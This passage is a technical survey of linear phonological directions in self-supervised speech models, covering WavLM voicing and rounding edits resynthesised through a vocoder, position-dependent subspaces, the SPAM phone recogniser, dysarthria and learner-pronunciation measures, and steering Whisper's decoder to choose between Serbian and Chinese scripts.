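Choi and colleagues also edited single phones at seven strengths from −5 to 5 and inspected their spectrograms, which show how the energy at each frequency changes over time. Each series follows one phone, so it avoids the problem of averaging.

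Adding the voicing vector to [b] at different strengths changed its voice onset time, the delay between the release of the lips and the start of vocal fold vibration. Negative strengths lengthened the delay, as in a [p]. Positive strengths shortened it, and at large values the voicing began before the release. Producing several distinct degrees of voicing in a single consonant is better evidence for gradual control than the pooled correlation.

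The nasal vector weakened the burst of [b], the short puff of noise at its release, and added a low-frequency hum. Both changes are expected when [b] shifts toward [m]. The strident vector added noise above 4,000 Hz and removed the burst.

Every frame of the phone receives the same vector, so the edit contains no information about timing. The timing of the sound still changed, with voicing starting earlier and bursts disappearing. Choi and colleagues infer that WavLM's activations encode how a sound unfolds over time as well as its average spectrum. The vocoder may also contribute, since it combines neighbouring frames when it generates audio and could have learned which sequences of events normally occur.

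In the last case, they added the rounding vector to [i], the vowel in *see*. All of its formants fell, as they do when a speaker rounds the lips. The result should resemble the [y] in French *tu*. Choi and colleagues point out that English has no front rounded vowel, so the vector seems to extend to a combination of features that WavLM did not learn from English. The combination may be less foreign to English than this suggests, though, because many Americans pronounce the vowel in *two* with the tongue well forward, and TIMIT has a separate label for that variant.

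The rounding vector depends on the recordings used to compute it. In TIMIT, rounded and unrounded vowels differ less in F1 than in F2 or the third formant, F3, and the TIMIT vector had its weakest correlation with F1. In VoxAngeles, the vowels differ least in F3, and the VoxAngeles vector had its weakest correlation with F3. Choi and colleagues' rounding vector is thus the typical difference between the rounded and unrounded vowels of one dataset, including any other properties in which those vowels happen to differ.

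### How many recordings a vector needs

Choi and colleagues tested how much data a phonological vector requires. They drew $N$ recorded phones with a given feature and $N$ without it, computed a vector from these and took its cosine with the vector from the full training data. They repeated this 1,000 times each for $N$ = 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256. The cosine was around 0.5 when $N$ was 4 and close to 1 when $N$ was 256.

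Simple averaging accounts for both figures. If each recording equals its group average plus independent random noise, the squared length of the error in the vector shrinks in proportion to $1/N$, and the cosine is roughly

$$\cos \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + k/N}},$$

where $k$ is the squared length of the error at $N = 1$, divided by the squared length of the full vector. A cosine of 0.5 at $N = 4$ requires $k = 12$. The formula then gives 0.76 for 16 phones, 0.92 for 64 and 0.98 for 256.

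A vector from a single pair of phones, such as [b] and [p], has a cosine of only about 0.5 with the full vector, even when it draws on hundreds of recordings. A vector from four randomly chosen phones on each side does at least as well. The variety of phones therefore matters more than the number of recordings for approximating the full vector.

Choi and colleagues tested every pair of phones in which only one has a given feature, so [m] and [s] count as a voicing pair even though they also differ in nasality and stridency.

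However, the test treats the full vector as the correct answer, even though that vector is an average over all consonants and includes differences other than voicing. A well-matched pair such as [d] and [t] could have a low cosine with it and still isolate voicing better than the full vector does.

The paper's headline example, in which [d] − [t] turns [p] into [b], describes the analogy test. In the audio experiment, Choi and colleagues instead added the average difference between all voiced and all voiceless consonants, and their published voicing spectrogram starts from [b].

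### Changing one feature without the others

If each vector controlled a single feature, a user could add voicing to a sound without making it more nasal. To see how far the vectors overlap, Choi and colleagues computed the cosine between every two of the eight. The vowel vectors are nearly perpendicular to the consonant vectors, but within each group some cosines exceed 0.5 in one direction or the other:

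- The nasal, sonorant and voice vectors point in similar directions.
- The strident and sonorant vectors point in roughly opposite directions.
- The high and low vectors are strongly opposed.
- In VoxAngeles, the round vector is also similar to high and back, and opposed to low.

Choi and colleagues regard these cosines as evidence that the vectors capture real relationships between the features. For example, high and low vowels have opposite values of F1, and all nasals are sonorants.

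Some of the overlap follows from the way the groups are defined. Take high, mid and low vowels in equal numbers, and suppose that their average activations $H$, $M$ and $L$ are perpendicular and of length 1, so that mid vowels are not between the other two in any useful sense. The vectors are

$$v_{\text{high}} = H - \tfrac{1}{2}(M + L), \qquad v_{\text{low}} = L - \tfrac{1}{2}(H + M).$$

The two vectors have a dot product of −0.75 and each has a squared length of 1.5, so their cosine is −0.5. This invented model has no scale of vowel height, but the vectors still point in partly opposite directions because each subtracts the vowels that the other adds. Only a cosine well below −0.5 would suggest that the vowels lie along one line.

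The same effect makes the voicing vector impure. By the usual count, English has 24 consonants, 15 of them voiced. Seven of the voiced consonants are sonorants ([m], [n], [ŋ], [l], [r], [w] and [j]), while none of the nine voiceless consonants are. The average voiced consonant is therefore partly a sonorant, so adding the voicing vector to [p] should move it somewhat towards [m] and [l] as well as towards [b].

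How much this affects the audio is uncertain. The voicing and sonorant vectors can have a high cosine because the voicing vector contains some sonorance, because the sonorant vector contains some voicing, or both. Adding the voicing vector would add sonorance as a side effect only if the voicing vector contains some. One could test this by adding the voicing vector and measuring nasality and sonorance as well as voicing. Choi and colleagues mostly checked each vector only against the measure for its own feature. The main exception is their test of rounding on three formants. In VoxAngeles, F1 fell in that test, as it also would if the vowels had become higher.

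The strident edit of [b] probably had a side effect too. Most strident consonants in English are fricatives, such as [s], which have continuous noise and no burst. The vector added the noise and removed the burst, so it changed both the consonant's stridency and how it blocks the air. Choi and colleagues treat the loss of the burst as a sign that the edit is coherent, which is reasonable if the aim is to produce a natural fricative. But this loss does not fit the "intervention" sense of linearity, which requires other properties to stay the same.

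A vector built from matched pairs might be more selective. Averaging the differences [b] − [p], [d] − [t], [z] − [s] and so on would cancel sonorance, because neither sound in any pair is a sonorant. English has only eight such pairs, so the peculiarities of each pair would affect the average more.

### What the vocoder contributes

All of these results depend on a second network, the vocoder. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that some effects may come from the vocoder rather than WavLM, and that they evaluated only one vocoder. The English and multilingual versions share the same design, so their agreement does not rule out this possibility.

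As a check, they resynthesised speech with λ set to 0, which leaves the activations unchanged. The acoustic measures stayed close to those of the original recordings, which rules out large errors in ordinary resynthesis. But the vocoder learned from ordinary activations, and an activation shifted by five times the gap between two groups may be unlike any of them. In that case, the output depends on how the vocoder extrapolates.

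The measures moved in opposite directions for positive and negative strengths, and the high and low vectors had opposite effects on F1. This is some evidence that large shifts did more than degrade the audio, since degradation alone would tend to distort a measure in the same way at strengths of −5 and 5.

Choi and colleagues repeated the experiment, giving the vocoder MFCCs as input instead of WavLM's activations. MFCCs summarize the spectrum, and they had done surprisingly well on analogies when computed from isolated phones. With MFCCs, the strength of the vector had little or no correlation with the acoustic measures. There were weak exceptions for back vowels and stridency, but neither appeared on TIMIT. A difference of means and a vocoder are therefore not enough to produce the effects.

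MFCCs are a linear transformation of the energy in each frequency band, measured in decibels. Adding the MFCC vector for stridency should therefore make the high bands louder relative to the low ones, which would raise the centre of gravity if the vocoder inverted the features accurately. The centre of gravity hardly moved, which suggests that the MFCC vocoder responded poorly to shifted inputs. The comparison shows that WavLM's activations work better with this kind of vocoder, but it doesn't show that the spectrum has no direction for stridency. A more direct control would add a random vector of the same length to WavLM's activations.

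Choi and colleagues report acoustic measurements and their own reading of spectrograms, but no listening test that could show whether people hear a different consonant. A consonant with a lower centre of gravity and earlier voicing is probably more like [b], but both properties could change without changing which consonant an English speaker hears.

Even with a perfect vocoder, this experiment could not show whether WavLM itself uses the directions, because the edit comes after the model's last layer. The vocoder learned to extract whatever helps it reproduce the audio, which may include information that WavLM encodes but does not use for its own predictions.

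Testing whether WavLM itself uses voicing would require editing an earlier layer. For example, one could add the voicing vector to [p] in a middle layer, let the remaining layers run and see whether the last layer's activations move towards [b]. One could also check whether WavLM's predictions for nearby masked frames change as they would with a real [b]. Shim and colleagues' edits to Whisper's decoder have this form, as do experiments on accent in speech generators.

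## Neighbouring sounds in one frame, and reading features by projection

WavLM computes each frame's activation from the whole recording, so a frame in the middle of one phone can carry information about its neighbours. This is a problem for the idea that an activation is a sum of feature vectors. Suppose there were a single voicing vector $v$, which WavLM added for each voiced phone nearby and subtracted for each voiceless one. The activation for [t] in *obtain*, where [t] follows [b], would contain $v - v$, and the activation for [b] in *football*, where [b] follows [t], would contain $-v + v$. Both sums are 0, so neither would show which consonant was voiced.

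*Self-Supervised Speech Models Encode Phonetic Context via Position-dependent Orthogonal Subspaces* (Choi, Yeo et al., 2026) proposes that the models avoid this confusion by using different vectors for different positions. Voicing, for example, has one vector for the current phone, another for the previous phone and a third for the next phone. The vectors for each position span their own subspace, the set of points reachable by combining them, and these subspaces are nearly orthogonal (perpendicular) to one another.

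### A separate vector for each position

The calculation is still a difference of means. To get the voicing vector for the previous phone, Choi and colleagues take the middle frame of the current phone and group the recordings by the phone before it:

$$v^{-1} = \text{mean}(r \mid \text{previous phone voiced}) - \text{mean}(r \mid \text{previous phone voiceless}).$$

The vector for the current phone, $v^0$, groups the same kind of frames by the current phone instead.

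A toy example shows why perpendicular vectors help. Let $v^0 = (4, 2)$ and $v^{-1} = (-1, 2)$. They are perpendicular because their dot product is −4 + 4 = 0. The [t] in *obtain* is voiceless and follows a voiced phone, so its activation is $-v^0 + v^{-1} = (-5, 0)$. To recover each part, take the dot product with the relevant vector and divide by that vector's squared length:

$$\frac{(-5, 0)\cdot(4, 2)}{20} = -1, \qquad \frac{(-5, 0)\cdot(-1, 2)}{5} = 1.$$

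The current phone is voiceless and the previous one is voiced. For the [b] in *football*, the activation is (5, 0), and both signs reverse.

If $v^{-1}$ were (1, 2), the two vectors would no longer be perpendicular. The activation for [t] would be (−3, 0), and the reading for the previous phone would be −0.6, which would wrongly mark [b] as voiceless. A network could still separate the two vectors because they are not parallel, but it could not use the vectors themselves as probe weights, as it can when they are perpendicular.

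### Tests on single frames

In their earlier study, Choi and colleagues averaged all the frames in a phone, so different frames could have contributed different parts of the result. They later repeated the analogy test with only the middle frame of each phone. Success rates were about as high as with averaging, and often higher, so a single frame is enough.

They then used the same middle frame to test analogies about phones one or two places before or after it. In an analogy about the previous phone, "[b]" stands for any frame whose phone follows a [b]. The analogies worked for immediate neighbours, mainly in the later layers, and almost never for phones two places away.

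Another test did the reverse and looked for one phone's features in frames from the phones around it. In WavLM, the success rate was high throughout the phone itself, lower in the immediate neighbours and near zero beyond them. HuBERT showed a similar pattern on TIMIT but a weaker one on VoxAngeles, and wav2vec 2.0 did poorly on both. Mel spectrograms and MFCCs worked only near the centre of the phone.

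The models may encode neighbouring sounds because they were trained on masked audio. Choi and colleagues masked stretches of about 205 milliseconds and compared the activations with those for the unmasked audio. In HuBERT and WavLM, the two became more similar with each successive layer. In wav2vec 2.0, the similarity peaked in an intermediate layer and then fell. The layers with the highest similarity roughly match those where each model did best on analogies.

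### Are the positions really separate?

Choi and colleagues used WavLM's last layer to compute vectors for eight features at five positions, from two phones before to two phones after. Vectors for different positions had much lower cosines than vectors for the same position. This counts against a single voicing vector for all positions. It is weaker evidence that training made the vectors for different positions perpendicular, because unrelated directions in a thousand-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular anyway.

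The relations between features were similar at every position. For example, the high and low vectors were opposed whether they described the current phone or the one before it. Choi and colleagues conclude that each position has its own copy of the same phonological space. However, as with the earlier vectors, part of this opposition follows from how the groups are defined.

They also compared cosines within and across positions in every layer of all three models, and the cosines within positions were always higher. This comparison somewhat overstates the separation between positions. The "within" group contains only pairs that share both a position and a class (vowels or consonants). All other pairs fall in the "across" group, including pairs of vowel and consonant vectors from the same position, which are nearly perpendicular for a reason other than position.

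On average, the vectors for the current phone are the longest, those for its immediate neighbours are shorter, and those for phones two places away are shorter still.

If the vectors are tied to phones, the vector that a frame most resembles should change when one phone ends and the next begins. Choi and colleagues tested this on the five frames on either side of hand-marked boundaries in TIMIT where a feature changes, such as from a voiceless phone to a voiced one. In this example, frames should resemble $v^{+1}$ before the boundary, while the voiced phone is still the next phone, and $v^0$ after it, when the voiced phone is the current one. On average, the two similarity curves crossed at the marked boundary. The curves for the current and previous phone likewise crossed at the boundary where the phone ends.

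The alternative is that WavLM encodes what happened a fixed time earlier or later, regardless of where phones begin. Average curves cannot easily rule this out, because a fixed shift of about one phone's length could also make them cross near the boundary. A plot of one whole utterance is more informative, because it shows the similarities staying roughly level within a phone and jumping near its edges, whereas a fixed time shift would put many of the jumps inside phones. This pattern is clear for some phones and irregular for others. The utterance is also a favourable case, because every speaker in TIMIT reads the same sentence, "She had your dark suit in greasy wash water all year", so other recordings of it helped to define the vectors.

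### Why analogies fail two phones away

The staircase pattern extends to phones two places away, even though analogies about those phones almost never succeed. Choi and colleagues suggest that arithmetic on single frames is noisy because each frame mixes many components, so the success rate underestimates how much context is present.

An invented example shows that such noise can make the test fail even when the features are perfectly linear. Suppose each activation has three perpendicular parts:

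- a part common to all frames, with a squared length of 1
- a part for the phone two places back, with a squared length of $S$, which obeys the analogy exactly
- everything else, with a squared length of 1, which is unrelated from one recording to the next.

In the sum [p] + [d] − [t], the common part appears once and the phone part equals that of [b]. But the unrelated parts of three recordings do not cancel, and their squared length grows to 3. The similarity to a recording of [b] is therefore

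$$\frac{1 + S}{\sqrt{(2 + S)(4 + S)}}.$$

To pass, the analogy's score must exceed the average similarity between [b] and the other three phones. If the four phone parts form a square, with [b] opposite [t], that average is $(1 - S/3)/(2 + S)$. When $S = 1$, the analogy scores 0.52 against a baseline of 0.22 and passes. When $S = 0.1$, it scores 0.37 against 0.46 and fails, although the phone part is equally linear in both cases.

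More random draws would not help the analogy test detect a weak direction, because it averages cosines, each of which includes the noise of four recordings. A difference of means can detect a weak direction that the analogy test misses, because it reduces the noise by averaging the activations themselves. That direction may still be too weak to be useful for reading a single frame.

### Separating speakers from sounds

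Liu, Tang and Goldwater (2023) had already found a similar separation between what someone says and who says it. *Self-supervised Predictive Coding Models Encode Speaker and Phonetic Information in Orthogonal Subspaces* studied networks that learn by predicting upcoming audio. They averaged the activations for each of 40 speakers and each of 39 phones, then found the directions along which the speakers differed most and those along which the phones differed most. In the largest network, the similarity between each of the top 20 speaker directions and the phone direction closest to it averaged 0.13 and reached at most 0.26, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means parallel.

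They also removed the speaker directions from the activations. For a speaker direction $u$ of length 1, replacing an activation $z$ with $z - (z \cdot u)u$ removes its component along $u$. After they removed all 40 directions, a linear probe's error in identifying the speaker rose from 0.45% to 82.30%, while its error in identifying the phone barely changed, from 25.18% to 25.37%. This is stronger evidence of separation than low cosines, because it shows that speaker information can be removed while phone information remains. A comparable test for position would remove the previous-phone vectors from WavLM's activations and check whether a probe can still identify the current phone.

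Mohamed, Liu and colleagues (2024) extended the result to HuBERT, wav2vec 2.0, WavLM and other models in *Orthogonality and isotropy of speaker and phonetic information in self-supervised speech representations*. They measured how much of the variation between phones remained as they removed the speaker directions. All the trained models scored high, but a HuBERT network with random weights also scored fairly high in its last layers. Some orthogonality therefore arises without learning, which is a reason to include an untrained network when testing the position vectors too.

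### Turning frames into feature scores

If a phonological vector can serve as its own probe, a researcher can use it to read a recording without changing anything. Bharadwaj and colleagues built a phone recogniser on this idea, using a method they call S3M-based Phonological Activation Mapping (SPAM), where S3M stands for self-supervised speech model. It scores each frame in WavLM's last layer for every feature.

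SPAM splits each PanPhon feature into two channels. For example, the voice+ vector is the average activation for voiced phones minus the average for all other phones. Extra channels cover silence and the two stages of a stop consonant, the closure and the release. The score for frame $t$ on channel $i$ is

$$m_{t,i} = \frac{4}{\lambda_i}\,(r_t \cdot v_i - \alpha_i).$$

Here $\alpha_i$ is the midpoint between the two groups' average dot products with $v_i$, and $\lambda_i$ is the gap between those averages. Dividing by the gap puts all channels on the same scale, where the group with the property averages 2 and the group without it averages −2.

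In the toy example from the start, the voicing vector was (3, 1.5), and the dot products were 9 for [p], 7.5 for [t], and 19.5 for both [b] and [d]. The group averages are 8.25 and 19.5, so the midpoint is 13.875 and the gap is 11.25. The scores are then 2 for [b] and [d], −1.73 for [p] and −2.27 for [t].

To name a phone, SPAM maps the scores of its middle frame to the range from 0 to 1. For each phone in PanPhon, it then averages the scores of the channels that should be active for that phone. It picks the phone with the highest average. SPAM can therefore name a phone that was absent from its training data, as long as PanPhon lists the phone's features.

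The segmenter finds boundaries by measuring changes between frames. The simplest signal is the cosine distance between the scores of adjacent frames, which peaks when many features change at once. Bharadwaj and colleagues add distances over slightly longer spans and a signal based on the position-dependent vectors. For the vector-based signal, a linear regression predicts the previous phone's scores from the current frame. Just after a boundary, the prediction should match an earlier frame better than the current one. The final signal compares frames of the mel spectrogram and uses neither WavLM nor phonological vectors. The segmenter multiplies all seven signals and marks a boundary at each prominent peak.

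### How well SPAM works

Bharadwaj and colleagues compared SPAM with three versions of WavLM that they fine-tuned on TIMIT. One labels every frame with a phone, one marks boundaries, and one is trained to transcribe phones without timing labels. They scored segmentation by R-value, where 100 is perfect and a boundary counts as correct if it falls within 20 milliseconds of the labelled one. They scored recognition by an error rate that gives partial credit for phones with similar features.

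| System | Segmentation, TIMIT | Segmentation, seven other datasets | Recognition error, TIMIT | Recognition error, three multilingual datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPAM | 80.0 | 72.0 | 22.9 | 28.9 |
| Frame labeller | 89.6 | 69.2 | 8.7 | 34.2 |
| Boundary marker | 85.8 | 68.5 | – | – |
| Transcriber | 70.6 | 61.9 | 7.2 | 22.0 |

SPAM segments TIMIT much less accurately than the frame labeller but does slightly better on average on the other datasets. Much of this lead comes from VoxAngeles, where SPAM scores 75.1 and the frame labeller 63.0. Without VoxAngeles, the average lead falls from 2.8 points to 1.3.

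Adding the mel spectrogram as the last signal raised the score from 78.7 to 80.0 on TIMIT and from 73.3 to 75.1 on VoxAngeles. The position-based signals added less, 1.1 points on TIMIT and 0.6 on VoxAngeles. Without the spectrogram, SPAM would still beat all three fine-tuned systems on VoxAngeles. But if the spectrogram helps about as much on the other datasets, it accounts for a large part of SPAM's small average lead.

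These ablations don't isolate the benefit of the phonological directions either. WavLM's raw activations also change at phone boundaries, so a segmenter that compared them directly might do nearly as well. A fairer test of what the directions add would compare the segmenter with a version that uses raw activations instead of feature scores.

SPAM's recognition error rises little outside TIMIT, which Bharadwaj and colleagues take as a sign that it avoids overfitting to English. But its error on TIMIT is already high, and the transcriber has a lower error than SPAM on all six datasets they tested, including the multilingual ones.

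Most of SPAM's errors come from the segmenter. When Bharadwaj and colleagues supplied the true boundaries, the recognition error fell to 11.1 on TIMIT and 8.4 on VoxAngeles. The segmenter missed 57% of the boundaries between two vowels or between a vowel and an approximant such as [w], where features change gradually. It also wrongly split 20% of stops.

With the true boundaries, the error on VoxAngeles was 6.4 for phones that occur in TIMIT and 9.4 for phones that don't. This is SPAM's best evidence for shared phonological directions, for the same reason as WavLM's success on analogies with unfamiliar phones. But the error measure gives credit for near misses, so an error of 9.4 does not mean that SPAM identifies the exact phone nine times out of ten.

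SPAM also needs very little labelled speech. Its scores hardly changed when Bharadwaj and colleagues cut the training data from 4,620 utterances to 18, less than a minute of speech. They suggest it could help linguists document endangered languages, which have few transcribed recordings.

### Measuring speech disorders

Dysarthria is a group of speech disorders in which neurological damage impairs control of the muscles used in speech. *Training-Free Cross-Lingual Dysarthria Severity Assessment via Phonological Subspace Analysis* (Muller, Ortiz Barrañón and Roberts, 2026) used phonological directions to estimate the severity of dysarthria. The study analysed recordings of 890 people, including healthy speakers, in English, Spanish, Dutch, Mandarin and French.

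For each language, they computed HuBERT directions from healthy speakers only. The nasality direction, for instance, is the average activation for [m], [n] and [ŋ] minus the average for [p], [b], [t], [d], [k] and [g]. They then took the dot product of each speaker's phones with the direction and measured how well the two groups separate:

$$d' = \frac{\mu_{\text{nasal}} - \mu_{\text{oral}}}{s},$$

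where the $\mu$ terms are the speaker's average dot products for each group and $s$ is the typical spread within a group. One healthy speaker had a $d'$ of 4.2 for nasality, and one with severe dysarthria had 1.1.

This method does use phonological directions as the earlier sections describe them. For all five consonant features, separation fell as severity rose, with pooled rank correlations between −0.47 and −0.55. Within individual datasets, the correlations ranged from about −0.33 to −0.92.

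Several things other than articulation could contribute. The software that marks phone boundaries is less accurate on severely impaired speech, which would make the groups less distinct. Excluding the 10% of speakers with the poorest alignments strengthened the correlations, but alignment quality was measured only by the number of phones found per sentence, which does not reveal misplaced boundaries. The directions were also defined using speech from the same healthy speakers who served as controls, which could make the controls look better separated.

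Speakers with more recorded phones also tended to have a higher $d'$, so Muller and colleagues recalculated it from exactly 30 phones per group for each speaker. They report that all five correlations became stronger, but their figures show that the correlation for voicing weakened from −0.527 to −0.492. The correlation for nasality strengthened from −0.547 to −0.689, so the amount of speech does not explain the main result.

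Recording conditions make the absolute scores hard to interpret. With equal numbers of phones, the average nasality $d'$ for healthy English speakers was 4.76 in one dataset, 3.40 in another and 1.91 in a third. Muller and colleagues' pooled thresholds would place the last group in the range for moderate dysarthria. The researchers recommend using the method to rank speakers recorded in the same way and to help with screening, but not to diagnose.

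A follow-up, *Phonological Subspace Collapse Is Aetiology-Specific and Cross-Lingually Stable* (Muller, Ortiz Barrañón and Roberts, 2026), tested whether different diseases affect different features. It used six speech models to analyse 3,374 speakers of 12 languages. Groups of patients differed on average, but classifying individuals by disease was unreliable (F1 score of 22.6%).

Muller and colleagues also report that each disease has a similar profile across languages, citing cosines above 0.95 between the languages' sets of five consonant scores. This measure is too lenient to show much, because all five scores are normally positive, and even profiles as different as (4, 3, 3, 3, 3) and (2, 2, 1, 2, 1) have a cosine of 0.96. The average cosine was 0.979 both for speakers with Parkinson's disease and for healthy speakers.

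The decline may also not be specific to phonological features. Anything that makes a speaker's activations more variable reduces $d'$ along any direction that separates two groups of phones. One could test this by repeating the analysis with arbitrary groups, such as [p], [d] and [s] against [b], [t] and [n]. If these lost as much separation as the phonological groups, the method would be measuring a general deterioration in the activations.

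### Measuring a learner's pronunciation

In *A Native-Reference Coordinate Geometry for L2 Pronunciation Deviation Using Self-Supervised Speech Models*, Raissi, Phan and Kurimo (2026) used a related approach to study English learners' pronunciation. They averaged the activations for each phone in TIMIT's native speech and found the few directions along which these averages differ most. They then projected learners' spontaneous speech onto these directions and measured how far each phone lay from its native average.

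More proficient speakers tended to be closer to the native averages, with rank correlations of up to about −0.5. Systems trained on proficiency ratings reach about 0.83 on the same task, but they can also use information other than pronunciation. The ratings cover overall speaking ability, so the correlation does not show how well the distance measures pronunciation.

The correlations were stronger when Raissi and colleagues compared phones with the same neighbours. For the smaller of their two WavLM models, the correlation went from −0.39 for single phones to −0.47 for phones matched on both neighbours. This is consistent with each frame also encoding the surrounding phones, since matching the neighbours removes differences unrelated to the learner's accent.

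This method uses the directions that most distinguish the native phone averages. Unlike the directions in SPAM and the dysarthria studies, they do not have to correspond to phonological features such as voicing or nasality. The result shows that a small phonetic subspace contains information related to proficiency, but it would hold even if phonological features had no directions of their own. A learner also cannot use the distance to work out what to change. That would require projecting the difference between the learner's [b] and the native [b] onto a voicing vector, and checking the result against a phonetician's judgement of the same recording.

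## Choosing between two scripts of one language

Serbian speakers write in both Cyrillic and Latin letters. Mandarin speakers use Simplified characters in mainland China and mostly Traditional ones in Taiwan. Whisper learned all of these scripts but has no special token for choosing one, so users cannot control which script appears, even when the words are right. Shim and colleagues call this script confusion. Readers may care a great deal about the script because scripts carry political associations. Croatian readers expect Latin letters, for example, and Taiwanese readers expect Traditional characters.

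Script confusion is separate from language confusion. *Phonological Interference in Multilingual Speech Models* (2026) reports language confusion in Whisper large-v3, which drops or translates part of a recording that mixes two languages.

Shim and colleagues controlled the script by adding vectors inside Whisper's decoder, so Whisper had to process the altered activations, which WavLM did not have to do in the voicing edits.

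### How often recognisers use the wrong script

A Serbian transcript is correct in either script, but Whisper also sometimes writes a language in a script that its speakers do not use, which is a more serious error. Rahman (2026), in *Script collapse in multilingual ASR*, measured this error for ten languages and ten speech recognisers, seven of them versions of Whisper. Rahman calculated the share of characters in each transcript that belong to the expected script, ignoring spaces and punctuation, and averaged it over all clips. Rahman calls an average below 10% script collapse.

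Twenty-one of the 100 pairs of recogniser and language collapsed. Whisper was the recogniser in 20 of them, although Rahman set its language token correctly every time.

| Language | Expected script | Whisper versions that collapsed | Usual substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malayalam | Malayalam | tiny, base, small, medium, large-v2, large-v3 | Latin in tiny and base, Devanagari in large-v3 |
| Bengali | Bengali | tiny, base, small, medium, large-v2 | Latin in tiny and base, Devanagari in the others |
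| Somali | Latin | base, small, medium, large-v2 | Arabic |
| Hindi | Devanagari | tiny, base | Latin |
| Georgian | Georgian | tiny, base | Latin |
| Pashto | Extended Arabic | tiny | Latin |

The 21% is not an estimate for languages in general, because Rahman chose these six languages for their sparse training data, which made collapse likely. Whisper collapsed in 20 of the 42 pairs that involve them. It never collapsed on the other four languages (Arabic, Persian, Urdu and Tamil).

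The word error rate, the usual measure of accuracy, does not show whether a model used the wrong script. Whisper large-v2's rate of 113% on Bengali (extra words can push the rate above 100%) shows that its transcripts are bad, but not that fewer than 1% of their characters are Bengali.

Whisper tends to write a whole transcript in one script. On Georgian, an average of 41% of large-v2's characters were in the Georgian script. This average mostly reflects differences between transcripts rather than mixing within them, since 41% of the transcripts were mainly in Georgian script and 57% mainly in Latin. This supports Shim and colleagues' decision to average activations over a whole transcript, because the script seldom changes partway through.

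Rahman's measure can also miss errors within a script. Pashto uses the Arabic script with extra letters that Arabic and Persian lack. Whisper large-v3 scores 100% on Pashto because nearly all the characters it outputs belong to the Arabic block of Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to each character. A separate study, *Benchmarking Multilingual Speech Models on Pashto* (Rahman, 2026), also required each transcript to contain at least one letter specific to Pashto. Only 0.8% of large-v3's transcripts passed, compared with 95.1% for MMS-1B, a multilingual recogniser from Meta. Whisper used the right script but the wrong orthography, mostly replacing the Pashto letters with their nearest Arabic equivalents.

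Neither study covers Serbian or Mandarin. The measure would not suit either language, because Serbian has no single expected script and Mandarin's Simplified and Traditional characters share a Unicode block.

### From two prompts to one vector

Shim and colleagues computed a script vector from Whisper's activations as it transcribed the same speech in two scripts. They took the clips from FLEURS, a collection of recordings of sentences read aloud in more than 100 languages, and used standard conversion tools to produce the correct text in both scripts. The procedure has six steps.

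1. Transcribe a clip twice, with a different prompt each time. The prompt is a short text placed before the transcript, as if Whisper had already written it. For Serbian, the prompts were *Ovo je srpska rečenica* and *Ово је српска реченица*, which both mean "this is a Serbian sentence".
2. Compare each transcript with the correct text in the intended script. Keep the clip only if both transcripts are close enough.
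3. In each decoder layer, average the activations over all the tokens of each transcript.
4. Average the results over ten clips, separately for each script.
5. Subtract one script's average from the other's. This gives one vector per layer.
6. While Whisper transcribes new audio, multiply each layer's vector by the steering strength and add it to that layer's activation for the current token. Repeat this for every token.

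If $\bar{x}_{\ell,i}$ is the average activation in layer $\ell$ for clip $i$, the vector that should turn Latin into Cyrillic is

$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} \bar{x}^{\text{Cyrillic}}_{\ell,i} \;-\; \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} \bar{x}^{\text{Latin}}_{\ell,i},$$

and the edited activation for token $t$ is $h_{t,\ell} + \sigma v_\ell$, where $\sigma$ is the steering strength.

The comparison in step 2 uses edit distance, the smallest number of characters to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another. Dividing by the length of the longer text gives a number between 0 and 1. Changing *rečenica* to *recenica* replaces one of eight letters, so the distance is 0.125. The distance between *rečenica* and реченица is 1, because a computer stores even the similar-looking Latin *e* and Cyrillic *е* as different characters. Shim and colleagues kept only transcripts with a distance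 below 0.4, which removes any Serbian transcript in the wrong script.

The same limit is probably too loose for Chinese, because the two scripts share many characters. The Chinese prompts, 这是一句普通话 and 這是一句普通話, differ in only two of their seven characters, a distance of 0.29. A perfect transcript in Simplified characters could therefore pass as Traditional. Such clips would add little or no script difference to the average, making the Chinese vector shorter and noisier.

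Shim and colleagues tried strengths from 0.1 to 0.5 on separate validation clips, and 0.1 was best in every test of script confusion. A strength of 0.1 adds a tenth of the gap between the averages at each decoder layer. These additions accumulate because each layer adds its own result to its input. If the vectors were identical in all layers and later layers left them unchanged, the total shift would be 0.4 times the gap in Whisper tiny, which has four decoder layers, and 3.2 times the gap in the large versions, which have 32. Real layers transform what they receive, so these figures are only a rough guide. Since 0.1 was also the lowest strength they tried, a lower one might work at least as well.

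### The direction of the subtraction

Shim and colleagues print the subtraction in the opposite order from the formula above, both in their equation and in a figure caption. Their order would point the vector away from the target script, but adding the vector raised Whisper tiny's score for Cyrillic from 0.10 to 0.54. They tried only positive strengths, so a negative strength cannot have corrected the direction. The vectors they used must therefore have pointed towards the target script. The mistake could be in the order of subtraction or in the labels for the two groups, but anyone repeating the experiment would need to subtract the source from the target.

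### Results by model size

The score is 1 minus the edit distance between the transcript and the correct text in the target script, so a perfect transcript scores 1. Before scoring, Shim and colleagues removed punctuation, spaces and any text outside the target script. The prompt column below uses the same prompts that produced the vectors. The last column uses vectors computed from a single clip.

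Scores for Serbian in Cyrillic:

| Whisper version | No prompt | Prompt | Steering, ten clips | Steering, one clip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tiny | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| base | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| small | 0.14 | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| medium | 0.44 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| large-v2 | 0.30 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| large-v3 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

Shim and colleagues also list a seventh model, "large", whose scores equal those of large-v3 to two decimal places in all 16 comparisons, across both languages, both scripts and every method. Two separately trained models are unlikely to match this closely, so "large" is probably large-v3 under another name, which would mean the results cover six models.

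Steering helps most where prompting fails. A Cyrillic prompt has little effect on Whisper tiny, but the vector raises the model's score more than fivefold. The vector can still be computed from prompted transcripts because the filter searches the 2,944 clips in the Serbian training set and keeps the rare ones on which the prompt worked. Steering then applies the difference found in those clips to every clip.

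The scores combine errors of script and errors of wording, since a transcript can be in Cyrillic and still contain the wrong words. The scores for Serbian in Latin letters help to separate the two. Whisper tiny reaches only 0.64 in Latin when steered towards it, so its 0.54 in Cyrillic is not far below the limit set by how well it transcribes Serbian. Large-v2 scores 0.96 in Latin and 0.94 in Cyrillic, so steering changes its script with almost no loss of accuracy in the words, as the "intervention" sense of linearity requires.

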